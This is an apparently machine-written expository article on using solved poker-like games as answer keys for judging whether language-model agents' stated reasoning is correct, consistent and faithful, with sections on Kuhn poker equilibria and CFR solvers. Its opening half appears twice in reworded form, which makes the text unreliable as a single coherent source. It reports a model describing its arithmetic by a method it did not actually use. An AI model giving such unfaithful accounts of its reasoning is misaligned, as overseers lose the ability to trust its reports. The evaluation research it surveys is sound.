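# Using approximately solved imperfect-information games as ground truth for judging agent reasoning

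## What a solved game can say about an agent's reasoning

A game has hidden information, also called imperfect information, when a player must act without knowing everything that has already happened. Poker is the usual example, since players cannot see each other's cards. Auctions and negotiations also have hidden information. For some of these games, a program can compute a strategy that an opponent can barely exploit, the value of each action, and the probabilities a player should assign to the hidden cards. The game is then considered solved, at least approximately.

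Researchers who evaluate AI agents have started to use solved games as answer keys. Most of the agents are language models, which can write out some reasoning before they act. A model playing poker may write that its opponent is probably bluffing, so it should call the bet. Researchers can check both claims against numbers from the game's solution, whereas they couldn't look up the true odds that a business rival was bluffing. They need a different kind of evidence to tell whether the model called because of what it wrote.

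### Kuhn poker

Around 1950, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough that he could work out every optimal strategy by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Two players each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and take one card. The third card stays face down.

Player 1 acts first and either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 either folds or calls by matching the bet. If player 1 checks, player 2 either checks or bets one chip. If player 2 bets, player 1 must call or fold. A player who folds loses the ante. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip after two checks and two chips after a called bet. With six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, a hand can play out in thirty ways.

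Suppose player 1 holds the queen, checks, and faces a bet. Player 2 has either the jack or the king, but player 1 cannot tell which and so has to treat both situations alike. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable situations an information set. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts 3.19 × 10¹⁴ in the smallest variant of poker that people play competitively.

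A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives a probability for each legal action at each information set. It is a mixed strategy if it randomises at some of them. Good poker players have to randomise. Suppose player 1 holds the queen and checks. If player 2 bets only with the king, player 1 can safely fold to every bet. If player 2 also bets every jack, half of the bets are bluffs and player 1 should always call, which makes bluffing a bad idea. At some bluffing rate between these two, player 1 does equally well by calling and by folding.

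Let *p* be the probability that player 2 holds the jack when betting. Calling wins two chips with probability *p* and loses two otherwise, for an average of 4*p* − 2. Folding loses one chip, so the two options are equal when *p* = 1/4. Player 2 always bets the king, so player 2 must bet the jack one time in three for one bet in four to be a bluff.

That rate is part of the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. The table gives the whole equilibrium. Each cell is the probability of betting or calling at one of the twelve information sets, and the player otherwise checks or folds.

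| Card | Player 1, first action: bet | Player 1, after checking and facing a bet: call | Player 2, after a check: bet | Player 2, facing a bet: call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | *a* | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | *a* + 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | 3*a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Player 2 has only this one equilibrium policy, but player 1 has one for every value of *a* from 0 to 1/3. With *a* = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet, even with the king. With *a* = 1/3, player 1 always bets the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. Neither policy is a mistake, though the first looks timid and the second fairly bold.

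The game slightly favours player 2. Against player 2's equilibrium policy, player 1 averages −1 chip with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and +7/6 with the king. The three cards are equally likely, so player 1 averages −1/18 of a chip per hand for any choice of *a*. This average is the value of the game. Kuhn thought player 1's disadvantage plausibly came from having to take the initiative.

He also analyzed the game at other stakes. With a bet of twice the ante, the game has an equilibrium in which nobody bluffs, and its value is 0. General poker wisdom such as "you have to bluff sometimes" therefore deserves caution, because changing the game by a single chip can make it untrue.

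A best response is the policy or action that earns the most against a given opponent policy, or under a given belief about the hidden card. Exploitability is how much a policy loses, relative to the game's value, against an opponent that plays a best response to it. If player 2 never bluffs with the jack but otherwise follows the table, player 1 can respond by betting every king and folding every queen when player 2 bets, since player 2 now bets only with a king. Player 1's average rises from −1/18 to +1/18 of a chip per hand, so never bluffing has an exploitability of 1/9.

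*Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) maps player 1's best response to player 2's strategy, which is defined by two frequencies once obvious blunders are ruled out. The map has six regions. In each region a single non-random policy earns player 1 the most, and the best policy changes at the borders. The borders meet at the equilibrium, where both frequencies are 1/3. This is the only point on the map where player 1 has nothing to exploit.

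### What a solver returns

A solver is a program that approximates an equilibrium, usually through repeated self-play. Its output is the reference policy, against which an evaluator scores an agent.

In the earlier example, player 1 holds the queen, has checked, and now faces a bet. The solver returns action frequencies, which are to call with probability *a* + 1/3, where *a* is whichever value the program settled on, and otherwise fold. It also returns action values, the expected payoff of each action when later play follows the reference policy. Here both are −1. Player 2's betting frequencies also determine what player 1 should believe about the hidden card. The jack and the king were equally likely at the deal, and player 2 always bets the king and bets the jack a third of the time, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/4 for the jack and 3/4 for the king. This is the equilibrium posterior,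 the correct belief if the opponent plays the reference policy.

The actions available at a decision sometimes differ in value. At the first decision of the hand, checking the queen is worth an average of −1/3 of a chip to player 1. Betting it is worth −1/2, because player 2 folds with the jack and calls with the king. An agent that bets the queen there therefore loses 1/6 of a chip more on average than one that checks, even against a perfect opponent.

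The reference policy can also fail to imply a belief. If it has *a* = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet, so a player 2 who sees one is at an information set with a reach probability of zero. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. To define a "correct" belief there, an evaluator has to add an assumption about how the bet came about.

A solver doesn't give reasons for the strategy it returns. For example, player 2's row for the jack gives a betting frequency of 1/3 after a check. Betting and checking are both worth −1 to player 2, so nothing at that information set explains why the frequency is a third and not a half. The reason is that bluffing at this rate makes player 1 indifferent between calling and folding with a queen. Anyone can work this out in Kuhn poker with the algebra above, but it is harder in larger games. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium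 Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) call the output of a hold'em solver "precise but not communicable" because it lists frequencies and values for many hands but leaves out the rule that would explain why two similar hands differ.

To remedy this, they fitted a decision tree to solver data covering more than 250 million decisions and turned its branches into short verbal rules. Language models given these rules roughly halved their distance from the solver's frequencies, from 0.211 to 0.100 on the paper's measure, without seeing the solver's answer for the hand in question. Still, the rules are summaries that people fitted to the solver's output afterwards. They can't be the solver's reasons, because it had none and only minimised an objective.

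There is no official explanation to compare with the agent's, so the evaluator has to pick out the claims in the agent's text that correspond to a number, such as how often the opponent bluffs or whether calling is worth more than folding, and check them one at a time. A solver is not much help with a remark like "I want to keep my opponent guessing" because it doesn't correspond to any particular quantity.

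### Correct, consistent, faithful

Given an agent's text and its action, we can ask whether the reasoning is correct (correctness), whether the action fits the reasoning (consistency), and whether the reasoning produced the action (faithfulness). An agent can meet some of these standards and fail others. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet is a convenient example, because the right choice between calling and folding depends on whether the player thinks the probability that the opponent holds the jack is above or below 1/4.

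An agent might write "the jack is 60% likely, so I call", and then call. Its belief is badly wrong, because the true probability is 25%, but its action fits that belief, since a call at 60% would earn 0.4 chips on average. Another agent might write "the jack is 10% likely" and also call. Its belief is wrong too, and its action contradicts that belief, since at 10% a call would lose 1.6 chips on average and a fold only one. A score based on actions alone would give both agents full marks, because against an equilibrium opponent calling and folding have the same expected value at the true probability.

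Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, turn this into two separate measurements at every decision of a game. They compare the agent's stated belief with the equilibrium posterior, and they compare its action with the best response to that stated belief, whether or not the belief was right. They note that an agent can fail either test while passing the other. The second measurement, which tests consistency, also depends on the solver to a limited extent. Checking whether an opening bet is a best response to some belief requires values for everything that might follow the bet, and the reference policy supplies them.

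Some consistency checks need no solver. If an agent writes that it will fold and then calls, anyone can see the mismatch. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) separates the question of whether an agent's action follows its stated conclusion from the question of whether that conclusion follows from its reasoning. The distinction matters because an agent may carry out its stated decision every time and still have reached that decision by a bad inference from its own premises.

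Judging correctness by the equilibrium posterior assumes that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. If player 2 instead bets every hand, player 2 is 50% likely to hold the jack when player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet. An agent that notices this and says so is right about its opponent, but its answer differs from the equilibrium posterior by 25 percentage points and is marked wrong. Kingston and colleagues, whose agents faced this kind of opponent, acknowledge the problem.

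Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful when it gives a correct causal account of the computation behind the output. It may leave out detail, but it must include the factors that made the difference. They describe a finding by Lindsey and colleagues about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Its internal activity showed that it had instead partly used a kind of lookup for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". The explanation was unfaithful because it didn't describe how the model reached its answer, even though the arithmetic was correct and agreed with that answer.

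Conversely, a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues allow for this by saying that sound logic is not a strict requirement for faithfulness, although they also list soundness among criteria that they call jointly necessary. It seems cleaner to keep soundness and faithfulness separate, because otherwise an agent with a mistaken belief about the jack could never give an honest account of why it called.

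In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They study driving models that describe the scene and justify a manoeuvre before they steer. Such a model could write a perfectly coherent justification while computing the steering by a route that bypasses the text. The same argument applies to card games. An agent might call with every queen out of habit and attach a suitable explanation about bluffing each time.

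I would trust the "not sufficient" half more than the "necessary" half.

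## What a solved game can say about an agent's reasoning

A game has hidden information, also called imperfect information, when a player must act without knowing everything that has already happened. Poker is the usual example, because players can't see each other's cards. Auctions and negotiations also involve hidden information. For some of these games, a program can compute a strategy that an opponent can barely exploit, the value of each action, and the probabilities a player should assign to the hidden cards. The game is then considered solved, at least approximately.

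Researchers have started to use solved games as answer keys for evaluating AI agents, most of which are language models that can write out some reasoning before they act. A model playing poker may write that its opponent is probably bluffing and that calling the bet is therefore right. In a solved game, both claims can be checked against computed values, whereas nobody could look up the true odds that a business rival is bluffing. Showing that the model called because of what it wrote requires a different kind of evidence.

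### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (around 1950), Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough that he could work out every optimal strategy by hand. In the usual modern version, the deck is a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Two players each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and take one card. The third card stays face down.

Player 1 either checks, which means passing without a bet, or bets one chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 either calls by matching the chip or folds. If player 1 checks, player 2 may check or bet one chip. If player 2 bets, player 1 must call or fold. A player who folds loses the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins one chip after two checks and two chips after a bet and a call. With six possible deals and five betting sequences, a hand can go thirty ways.

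Suppose player 1 holds the queen, checks, and faces a bet. Player 2 has either the jack or the king, but player 1 cannot tell which and so has to treat the two situations alike. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports 3.19 × 10¹⁴ in the smallest variant of poker that people play competitively.

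A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives a probability for each legal action at each information set. A mixed strategy randomises at some information sets. Play against a queen shows why a good player has to randomise. If player 2 bets only with the king after a check, player 1 can safely fold every queen that faces a bet. If player 2 also bets every jack, half of the bets player 1 faces with a queen are bluffs, so player 1 should call every time, which makes the bluffs a bad idea. At some bluffing rate between these extremes, player 1 does equally well by calling or folding with the queen.

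Let *p* be the probability that player 2 holds the jack when betting. Calling wins two chips with probability *p* and loses two otherwise, for an average of 4*p* − 2. Folding loses one chip, so calling and folding are equal when *p* = 1/4. Player 2 always bets the king, and so must bet the jack one time in three for one bet in four to be a bluff.

That rate is part of the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. The table gives the whole equilibrium. Each cell is the probability that the player bets or calls at one of the twelve information sets. Otherwise, the player checks or folds.

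| Card | Player 1, first action: bet | Player 1, after checking and facing a bet: call | Player 2, after a check: bet | Player 2, facing a bet: call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | *a* | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | *a* + 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | 3*a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Player 2 has only this one equilibrium policy. Player 1 has a family of them, one for each value of *a* from 0 to 1/3. With *a* = 1/3, player 1 always bets the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. With *a* = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet, even when holding the king, and this is also an equilibrium policy rather than a mistake.

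The game slightly favours player 2. Against player 2's equilibrium policy, player 1 averages −1 chip with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and +7/6 with the king. The three cards are equally likely, so player 1 averages −1/18 of a chip per hand, whatever the choice of *a*. This average is the value of the game. Kuhn thought player 1's disadvantage plausibly came from having to take the initiative.

He also solved the game for other stakes, and the results are a reason to be wary of general poker wisdom. When the bet is twice the ante, the game has a value of 0 and an equilibrium in which nobody bluffs. So "you have to bluff sometimes" is correct reasoning for player 2 in one version of the game, but bluffing is unnecessary in another that differs by a single chip.

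A best response is the policy or action that earns the most against a given opponent policy, or under a given belief about the hidden card. A policy's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to the game's value, against an opponent that plays a best response to it. If player 2 never bluffs with the jack but otherwise follows the table, player 1 can respond by betting every king and folding every queen that faces a bet, because player 2 then always holds the king. This raises player 1's average from −1/18 to +1/18 of a chip per hand, so player 2's policy has an exploitability of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

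Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, mapped how player 1's best response depends on player 2's strategy. Once obvious blunders are ruled out, player 2's strategy comes down to two frequencies. The map has six regions, and within each one a single non-random policy earns player 1 the most. The best response changes at the borders, which meet at a single point where both frequencies are 1/3. That point is the equilibrium and the only one where player 1 has nothing to exploit.

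### What a solver returns

A solver is a program that approximates an equilibrium, usually through repeated self-play. An evaluator scores an agent against the solver's output, called the reference policy.

In the earlier example, player 1 holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet. The solver returns action frequencies, which are to call with probability *a* + 1/3, for whichever *a* the program settled on, and fold otherwise. It also returns action values, the expected payoff of each action when later play follows the reference policy, and here both are −1. The opponent's betting frequencies also imply a belief about the hidden card. The jack and the king were equally likely at the deal, the king always bets and the jack bets a third of the time, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/4 for the jack and 3/4 for the king. This is the equilibrium posterior, which is what player 1 should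 believe if the opponent plays the reference policy.

The available actions sometimes differ in value. At the first decision of the hand, checking the queen is worth −1/3 to player 1 and betting it is worth −1/2, because a jack folds and a king calls. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that bets the queen loses 1/6 of a chip more on average than one that checks.

The reference policy can also fail to imply a belief. If it has *a* = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet, so the information set where player 2 sees an opening bet has a reach probability (the chance that play arrives there) of zero. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. An evaluator who wants a "correct" belief there has to add an assumption about how the bet came about.

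A solver returns frequencies and values but not the reasons for them. For example, player 2's column gives a betting frequency of 1/3 for the jack after a check. Betting and checking both yield −1 there, so nothing at that information set explains why the frequency is 1/3 rather than 1/2. The reason is that bluffing at this rate makes player 1 indifferent between calling and folding with the queen. The algebra above shows this for Kuhn poker, but such reasons are harder to find in larger games. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, call the output of a hold'em solver "precise but not communicable" because it lists frequencies and values for many hands but omits the rule that would explain why two similar hands differ.

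To remedy this, they fitted a decision tree to solver data from more than 250 million decisions and turned its branches into short verbal rules. Language models given these rules roughly halved their distance from the solver's frequencies, from 0.211 to 0.100 on the paper's measure, without seeing the solver's answer for the hand in question. Still, the rules are summaries that people fitted to the solver's output afterwards, since the solver only minimised a quantity and produced no reasons of its own.

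An evaluator therefore has no official explanation to compare with the agent's. The evaluator has to find the claims in the agent's text that correspond to numbers, such as how often the opponent bluffs or whether calling is worth more than folding, and check each one. A solver is little help with a remark like "I want to keep my opponent guessing", which doesn't correspond to any particular number.

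### Correct, consistent, faithful

Given an agent's text and its action, we can ask whether the reasoning is correct, whether the action fits the reasoning, and whether the reasoning produced the action. These properties are usually called correctness, consistency and faithfulness, and an agent's reasoning can have some of them without the others. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet is a convenient example, because the player should call if they think the probability that the opponent holds the jack is above 1/4, and fold if they think it is below.

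An agent might write "the jack is 60% likely, so I call", and call. Its belief is badly wrong, because the true probability against an equilibrium opponent is 25%. The call still fits the belief, since at 60% it would earn 0.4 chips on average. At 25%, calling and folding have the same expected value, so the agent loses nothing by calling and would get full marks if scored only on its actions. A second agent might write "the jack is 10% likely" and also call, which again loses nothing compared with folding. But at 10% a call would lose 1.6 chips on average and a fold only one, so this agent is wrong about the probability and also acts against its own stated belief.

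In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) make two measurements at each decision. They compare the agent's stated belief with the equilibrium posterior, and its action with the best response to that stated belief, whether or not the belief is correct. They point out that an agent can fail either test without failing the other. The second comparison, which measures consistency, makes modest use of the solver. Judging whether an opening bet is a best response to some belief requires a value for everything that might follow the bet, and the reference policy supplies those values.

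Some consistency checks need no solver. If an agent writes that it will fold and then calls, anyone can see that its action contradicts its stated conclusion. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) separates the step from reasoning to conclusion from the later step of acting on that conclusion. This distinction is worth keeping because an agent may carry out its stated decision every time and still have reached it by a bad inference from its own premises.

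An agent's stated belief can be correct and still differ from the equilibrium posterior, because that posterior assumes an equilibrium opponent. If player 2 bets every hand, the jack is 50% likely when player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet. An agent that has noticed this and says so is right about its opponent, but a comparison with the equilibrium posterior puts it off by 25 percentage points. Kingston and colleagues, who included an always-betting opponent among those they used, acknowledge this problem.

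Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful when it gives a correct causal account of the computation behind the output. It may leave out detail, but not the factors that determined the output. They describe a finding by Lindsey and colleagues about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Its internal activity showed a different process, including a kind of lookup for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". The model's explanation was correct arithmetic and agreed with its answer, but it left out much of how the model got there.

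A model may also reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues allow for this when they write that faithfulness does not strictly require sound logic, although they also list soundness among criteria they call jointly necessary. It seems cleaner to keep soundness and faithfulness separate, because otherwise an agent with a mistaken belief about the jack could never give a faithful account of why it called.

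*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) argues that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The paper concerns driving models that describe the scene and justify a manoeuvre before they steer. Such a model could write a perfectly coherent justification but compute the steering without using the text. Similarly, a card-playing agent might call with every queen out of habit and give a suitable explanation about bluffs each time.

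The claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness is less certain than the claim that it is not sufficient, because the proof of necessity assumes that each step in a faithful text follows correctly from the one before. Suppose an agent starts from "the jack is 10% likely", makes an arithmetic error and calls. The agent is inconsistent by Kingston and colleagues' measure, but its text still accurately records its reasoning. A failed consistency check therefore does not prove that the text was unfaithful.

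*SIFT* (2026) treats faithfulness as a yes-or-no fact that researchers cannot observe directly and have to approximate, for instance by planting a decisive cue that the model's text never mentions. Another approach is to edit the text. Under Foutter and colleagues' definition, if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right. In poker, an experimenter could change 10% to 60% in the agent's text and let it continue. If the text drives the action, a fold should become a call. The edit provides the causal evidence, and the solver gives the point, 1/4, at which the agent should switch.

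*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines models' internal activations as they play a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to three players and twenty cards. The researchers trained probes, simple statistical models that read a quantity off a network's activations, to recover an opponent's card. The probes did better than the models' verbal answers. The researchers then pushed the activations towards a stronger opposing card and checked whether the models' play changed to match. For gpt-oss-20B, one of the three models, it did so about half the time, which is chance level. The model may make little use of what it has worked out about the card, or the probe may have found a direction in the activations that the model does not use for betting. The game's equilibrium values cannot show which explanation is correct.

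### Why not just count the winnings?

A common objection to win rates is that they depend on luck, and in poker the effect of luck is surprisingly large. Bowling and colleagues imagine a player who exploits a strategy perfectly for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years. If the strategy loses an average of a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand to this player, it still has a one-in-twenty chance of finishing ahead.

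Playing more hands would fix that problem but not a second one, which the player 2 who never bluffs illustrates. Against an equilibrium player 1, this player wins 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, exactly what the equilibrium policy wins, because bluffing and checking with the jack are worth the same. Even a billion hands against that opponent would not reveal the weakness, which appears only against an opponent who tries to exploit it.

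In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) ran more than 40,000 matches between twelve language models in newly generated betting games, and solved 27 games exactly. In those 27, the frontier models played at the equilibrium value, while weaker models lost to the equilibrium. The frontier models' play is impressive, but a model could reach that level while bluffing at the wrong rate, and the result doesn't show what the models believed about the hidden cards.

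Negotiation also involves hidden information and is closer to what people want agents to do, but Yufeng Wang observes that it has no objective criterion for the correct action, and more computing power would not provide one. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same value, and an equilibrium policy guarantees at least that value against any opponent. Ganzfried (2016) notes in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that Nash equilibrium has no compelling theoretical justification outside this class of games.

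Bargaining games can have several equilibria, and players who follow different ones can both do badly. In a simple example, two people each name a share of ten dollars and get nothing if the shares add up to more than ten. Nine and one, five and five, and one and nine are all equilibria. If each person follows the equilibrium that gives them nine, both demand nine and both get nothing. Real negotiations seldom have even this much structure, because nobody has written down the possible moves or what each outcome is worth to the other side. An evaluator reading the transcript can still check whether the agent's offers fit its stated reasoning, but has no posterior or action values for checking the reasoning itself.

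## Choosing a game and computing the reference policy

An evaluator needs a game that a program can solve but that still requires the kind of reasoning being tested. The game's size is the main constraint, because a solver stores numbers for every action at every information set.

### Which game to solve

Besides Kuhn poker, evaluators often use three other small games. Leduc poker has a six-card deck with three ranks. Each player holds one card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. In Liar's Dice, players secretly roll one die each, then take turns making higher and higher claims about how many dice show a certain face until one challenges the other. In Goofspiel, both players choose a card from their hands at the same time, and the higher card wins a prize.

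Texas hold'em is far larger. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of each bet, while the no-limit version lets players bet any whole number of dollars, up to all they have. An endgame is the last part of a hold'em hand, treated as a separate game.

| Game (two players) | Information sets | What is hidden | Does the equilibrium mix? | Is an exact check possible? |
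|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | Opponent's card | Yes | Yes |
| Goofspiel, four cards each | 162 | Opponent's current bid | Yes | Yes |
| Leduc poker | 936 | Opponent's card | Yes | Yes |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | 24,576 | Opponent's die | Yes | Yes |
| No-limit hold'em endgame | Depends on the bet sizes allowed | Opponent's two cards | Yes | Yes, for those bet sizes |
| Limit hold'em | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | Opponent's two cards | Yes | Yes, with specialised methods |
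| No-limit hold'em | 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ | Opponent's two cards | Yes | No |

The counts for the four small games come from Kingston and colleagues, and those for full hold'em come from *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013). Checking the finished policy exactly means computing its exploitability, which conventionally requires traversing the whole game tree (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*).

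The number of information sets predicts how much computation a game takes to solve better than it predicts how hard the game is to think about. Johanson counted the information sets in two versions of no-limit hold'em in which players start with 200 big blinds. The version with a $2 big blind has 1.4 × 10⁴⁸, and the version with a $100 big blind has 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹, only because its players can choose between bets that differ by a smaller fraction of the big blind, such as $100 and $101. He also proposed a small no-limit game with a 20-card deck and two betting rounds, which a standard solver could handle in 7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 523 terabytes for limit hold'em.

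Some games that are small enough are still poor tests. Kingston and colleagues report that a random action is a best response to the agent's stated belief about half the time in Kuhn poker but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, so a lucky guess is much less likely to pass for good reasoning in Liar's Dice. They also used Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones. On their 2×2 board, the reference policy's action never varied with the situation in any match-up where they could check this, so an agent that ignored everything it saw could look much like the reference.

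Another drawback of Goofspiel and Dark Hex is that they have no random deals or dice rolls. A language model that always gives its most likely answer will play almost the same game each time against a predictable opponent, so a thousand games provide little more information than one. Kingston and colleagues withheld 19 of the 24 scores on each belief measure in these two games, 12 of them for this reason.

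### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most solvers use some form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. An action's regret is how much more a player would have earned by taking it. The program starts both players with a policy, typically one that gives every action equal probability, and has them play each other repeatedly. After each iteration, it shifts probability towards the actions with positive regret.

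The calculation begins with the counterfactual value of each action at an information set. This is the player's expected payoff if they had deliberately steered play to that information set and then taken the action, with both players otherwise following their current policies. Suppose both players in Kuhn poker start by choosing every action with probability 1/2, and player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet after checking. Player 2 bets equally often with the jack and the king, so player 2 is equally likely to hold either card. Calling is worth 0 and folding is worth −1, so player 1's current policy, which mixes them evenly, is worth −0.5.

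The regret for an action is its value minus the value of the current policy, here +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding. CFR multiplies this by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play to the information set. Player 1 gets the queen one time in three and player 2 bets half the time, so the weight is 1/6 and the weighted regrets are +1/12 and −1/12. The weight leaves out player 1's own probability of checking so that CFR keeps updating these regrets even if player 1 stops checking the queen.

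Over *T* iterations, the average regret for action *a* at information set *I* is

*R*(*I*, *a*) = (1/*T*) × Σ *w*ₜ(*I*) × [*v*ₜ(*I*, *a*) − *v*ₜ(*I*)]

where *w*ₜ(*I*) is the weight on iteration *t*, *v*ₜ(*I*, *a*) is the action's counterfactual value, and *v*ₜ(*I*) is the value of the policy on that iteration.

The program then uses regret matching to choose the next policy. It gives each action with positive regret a probability proportional to that regret, and gives the other actions zero. If three actions have total regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the positive regrets add up to 4, so the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If no action has positive regret, all actions get the same probability. Total and average regrets give the same policy, because dividing every regret by *T* doesn't change the proportions.

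Suppose that on the next iteration these three actions are worth 0, 4 and 2, and the weight is 1. The current policy earns 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1. The regrets therefore change by −1, +3 and +1, to 2, 4 and −1, and the new probabilities are 1/3, 2/3 and 0.

The last step is to average the policies from all iterations. At each information set, an iteration's weight is proportional to the probability that the player's own policy on that iteration leads there. If player 1 always bets the queen on some iteration, that iteration gets no weight in the decision after checking the queen, because its policy never reaches that decision.

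### Why the average policy is the reference

The policy on a single iteration can be very bad. Player 2 plays randomly on the first iteration, and against that play, betting the queen at the start of the hand is worth 0.5 and checking it is worth −0.25. Player 1 therefore bets every queen on the second iteration, which costs 1/6 of a chip against an equilibrium opponent. Later iterations correct this, but the corrections can overshoot.

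In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player could have earned more than ε extra per hand by using one fixed policy for the whole run, then neither can gain more than 2ε per hand by departing from the pair of average policies. Any fixed policy for player 1 earns the same on average against player 2's changing policies as against player 2's average policy. So player 1 can earn at most its mean from the run plus ε against that average policy. By the same argument for player 2, player 1's average policy earns at least that mean minus ε. Player 1 can therefore gain at most the difference, 2ε, and the same holds for player 2. This argument doesn't apply to the last policy of the run.

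Zinkevich and colleagues also proved a limit on how large the regret can be. After *T* iterations, a player's average regret is at most

Δ × |*I*| × √*A* / √*T*

where Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs, |*I*| is the number of the player's information sets, and *A* is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4, each player has six information sets and there are two actions, so the bound is about 34/√*T*. Guaranteeing an average regret below 0.01 would take about 11.5 million iterations.

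In practice, CFR is much faster than this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that plain CFR brings exploitability in Kuhn poker below 0.01 within 930 iterations. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of how to exploit weak opponents, ran CFR on Leduc poker for a million iterations and reached an exploitability below one millionth.

### What CFR+ changes

*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) presents a faster version of CFR that resets any negative total regret to zero after each iteration. In the example above, CFR+ would store 3, 1 and 0 rather than 3, 1 and −2. After the next iteration the regrets would be 2, 4 and 1, and the third action would have a probability of 1/7. Under plain CFR, the third action's total regret would be −1, so its probability would still be zero.

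CFR+ also updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average. In Tammelin's tests on a one-card poker game, the CFR+ average policy needed less than a tenth as many iterations as plain CFR. Bowling and colleagues later used CFR+ to solve limit hold'em. The gain is smaller in Kuhn poker, where *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports 340 iterations for CFR+ and 930 for plain CFR.

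Using the last policy is less of a problem in CFR+, where Tammelin found that it often came close to an equilibrium without any averaging. But the weighted average converged faster, and the last policy seemed to converge slowly when the deck was small. Most evaluations of language models use small decks, so the average is still the sensible reference.

CFR+ can be slow when some actions are disastrous. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, give the example of a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration gives all three the same probability, and the payoffs of 0 and 1 both look excellent next to the terrible one. CFR+ then takes 471,407 iterations to settle fully on the payoff of 1, while a version that gives early iterations less weight takes 970. This could matter in no-limit poker, where a player can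 risk a whole stack to win a tiny pot, but it hardly matters in Kuhn poker.

### Games that are too large to solve whole

An evaluator can handle a large game by abstraction, which means solving a smaller game that resembles it. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the starting hands in limit hold'em into ten groups by strength, and split each group into ten more on every later round. This cut the game to 57 million information sets, and running two billion iterations to solve it took less than two weeks on four processors. An evaluator can use the result in the full game by giving every hand in a group the same action probabilities.

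An agent may then be right about a difference between two hands that the reference treats as identical. Using more groups helps. In full limit hold'em, a policy computed with ten groups per round beat one computed with five by about 20 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Grouping hands by better criteria also helps. In *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026), a language model read the rules, proposed features of a good hand and scored each hand on them. In two no-limit endgames, grouping hands by these scores cut exploitability by up to 62% compared with grouping them by expected strength.

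Abstraction can also limit the bet sizes a solver considers, for example to half the pot, the whole pot and all of a player's chips. If the agent bets 70% of the pot, the reference policy has no entry for what follows, so the evaluator must either treat the bet as one of the listed sizes or solve that part of the game again.

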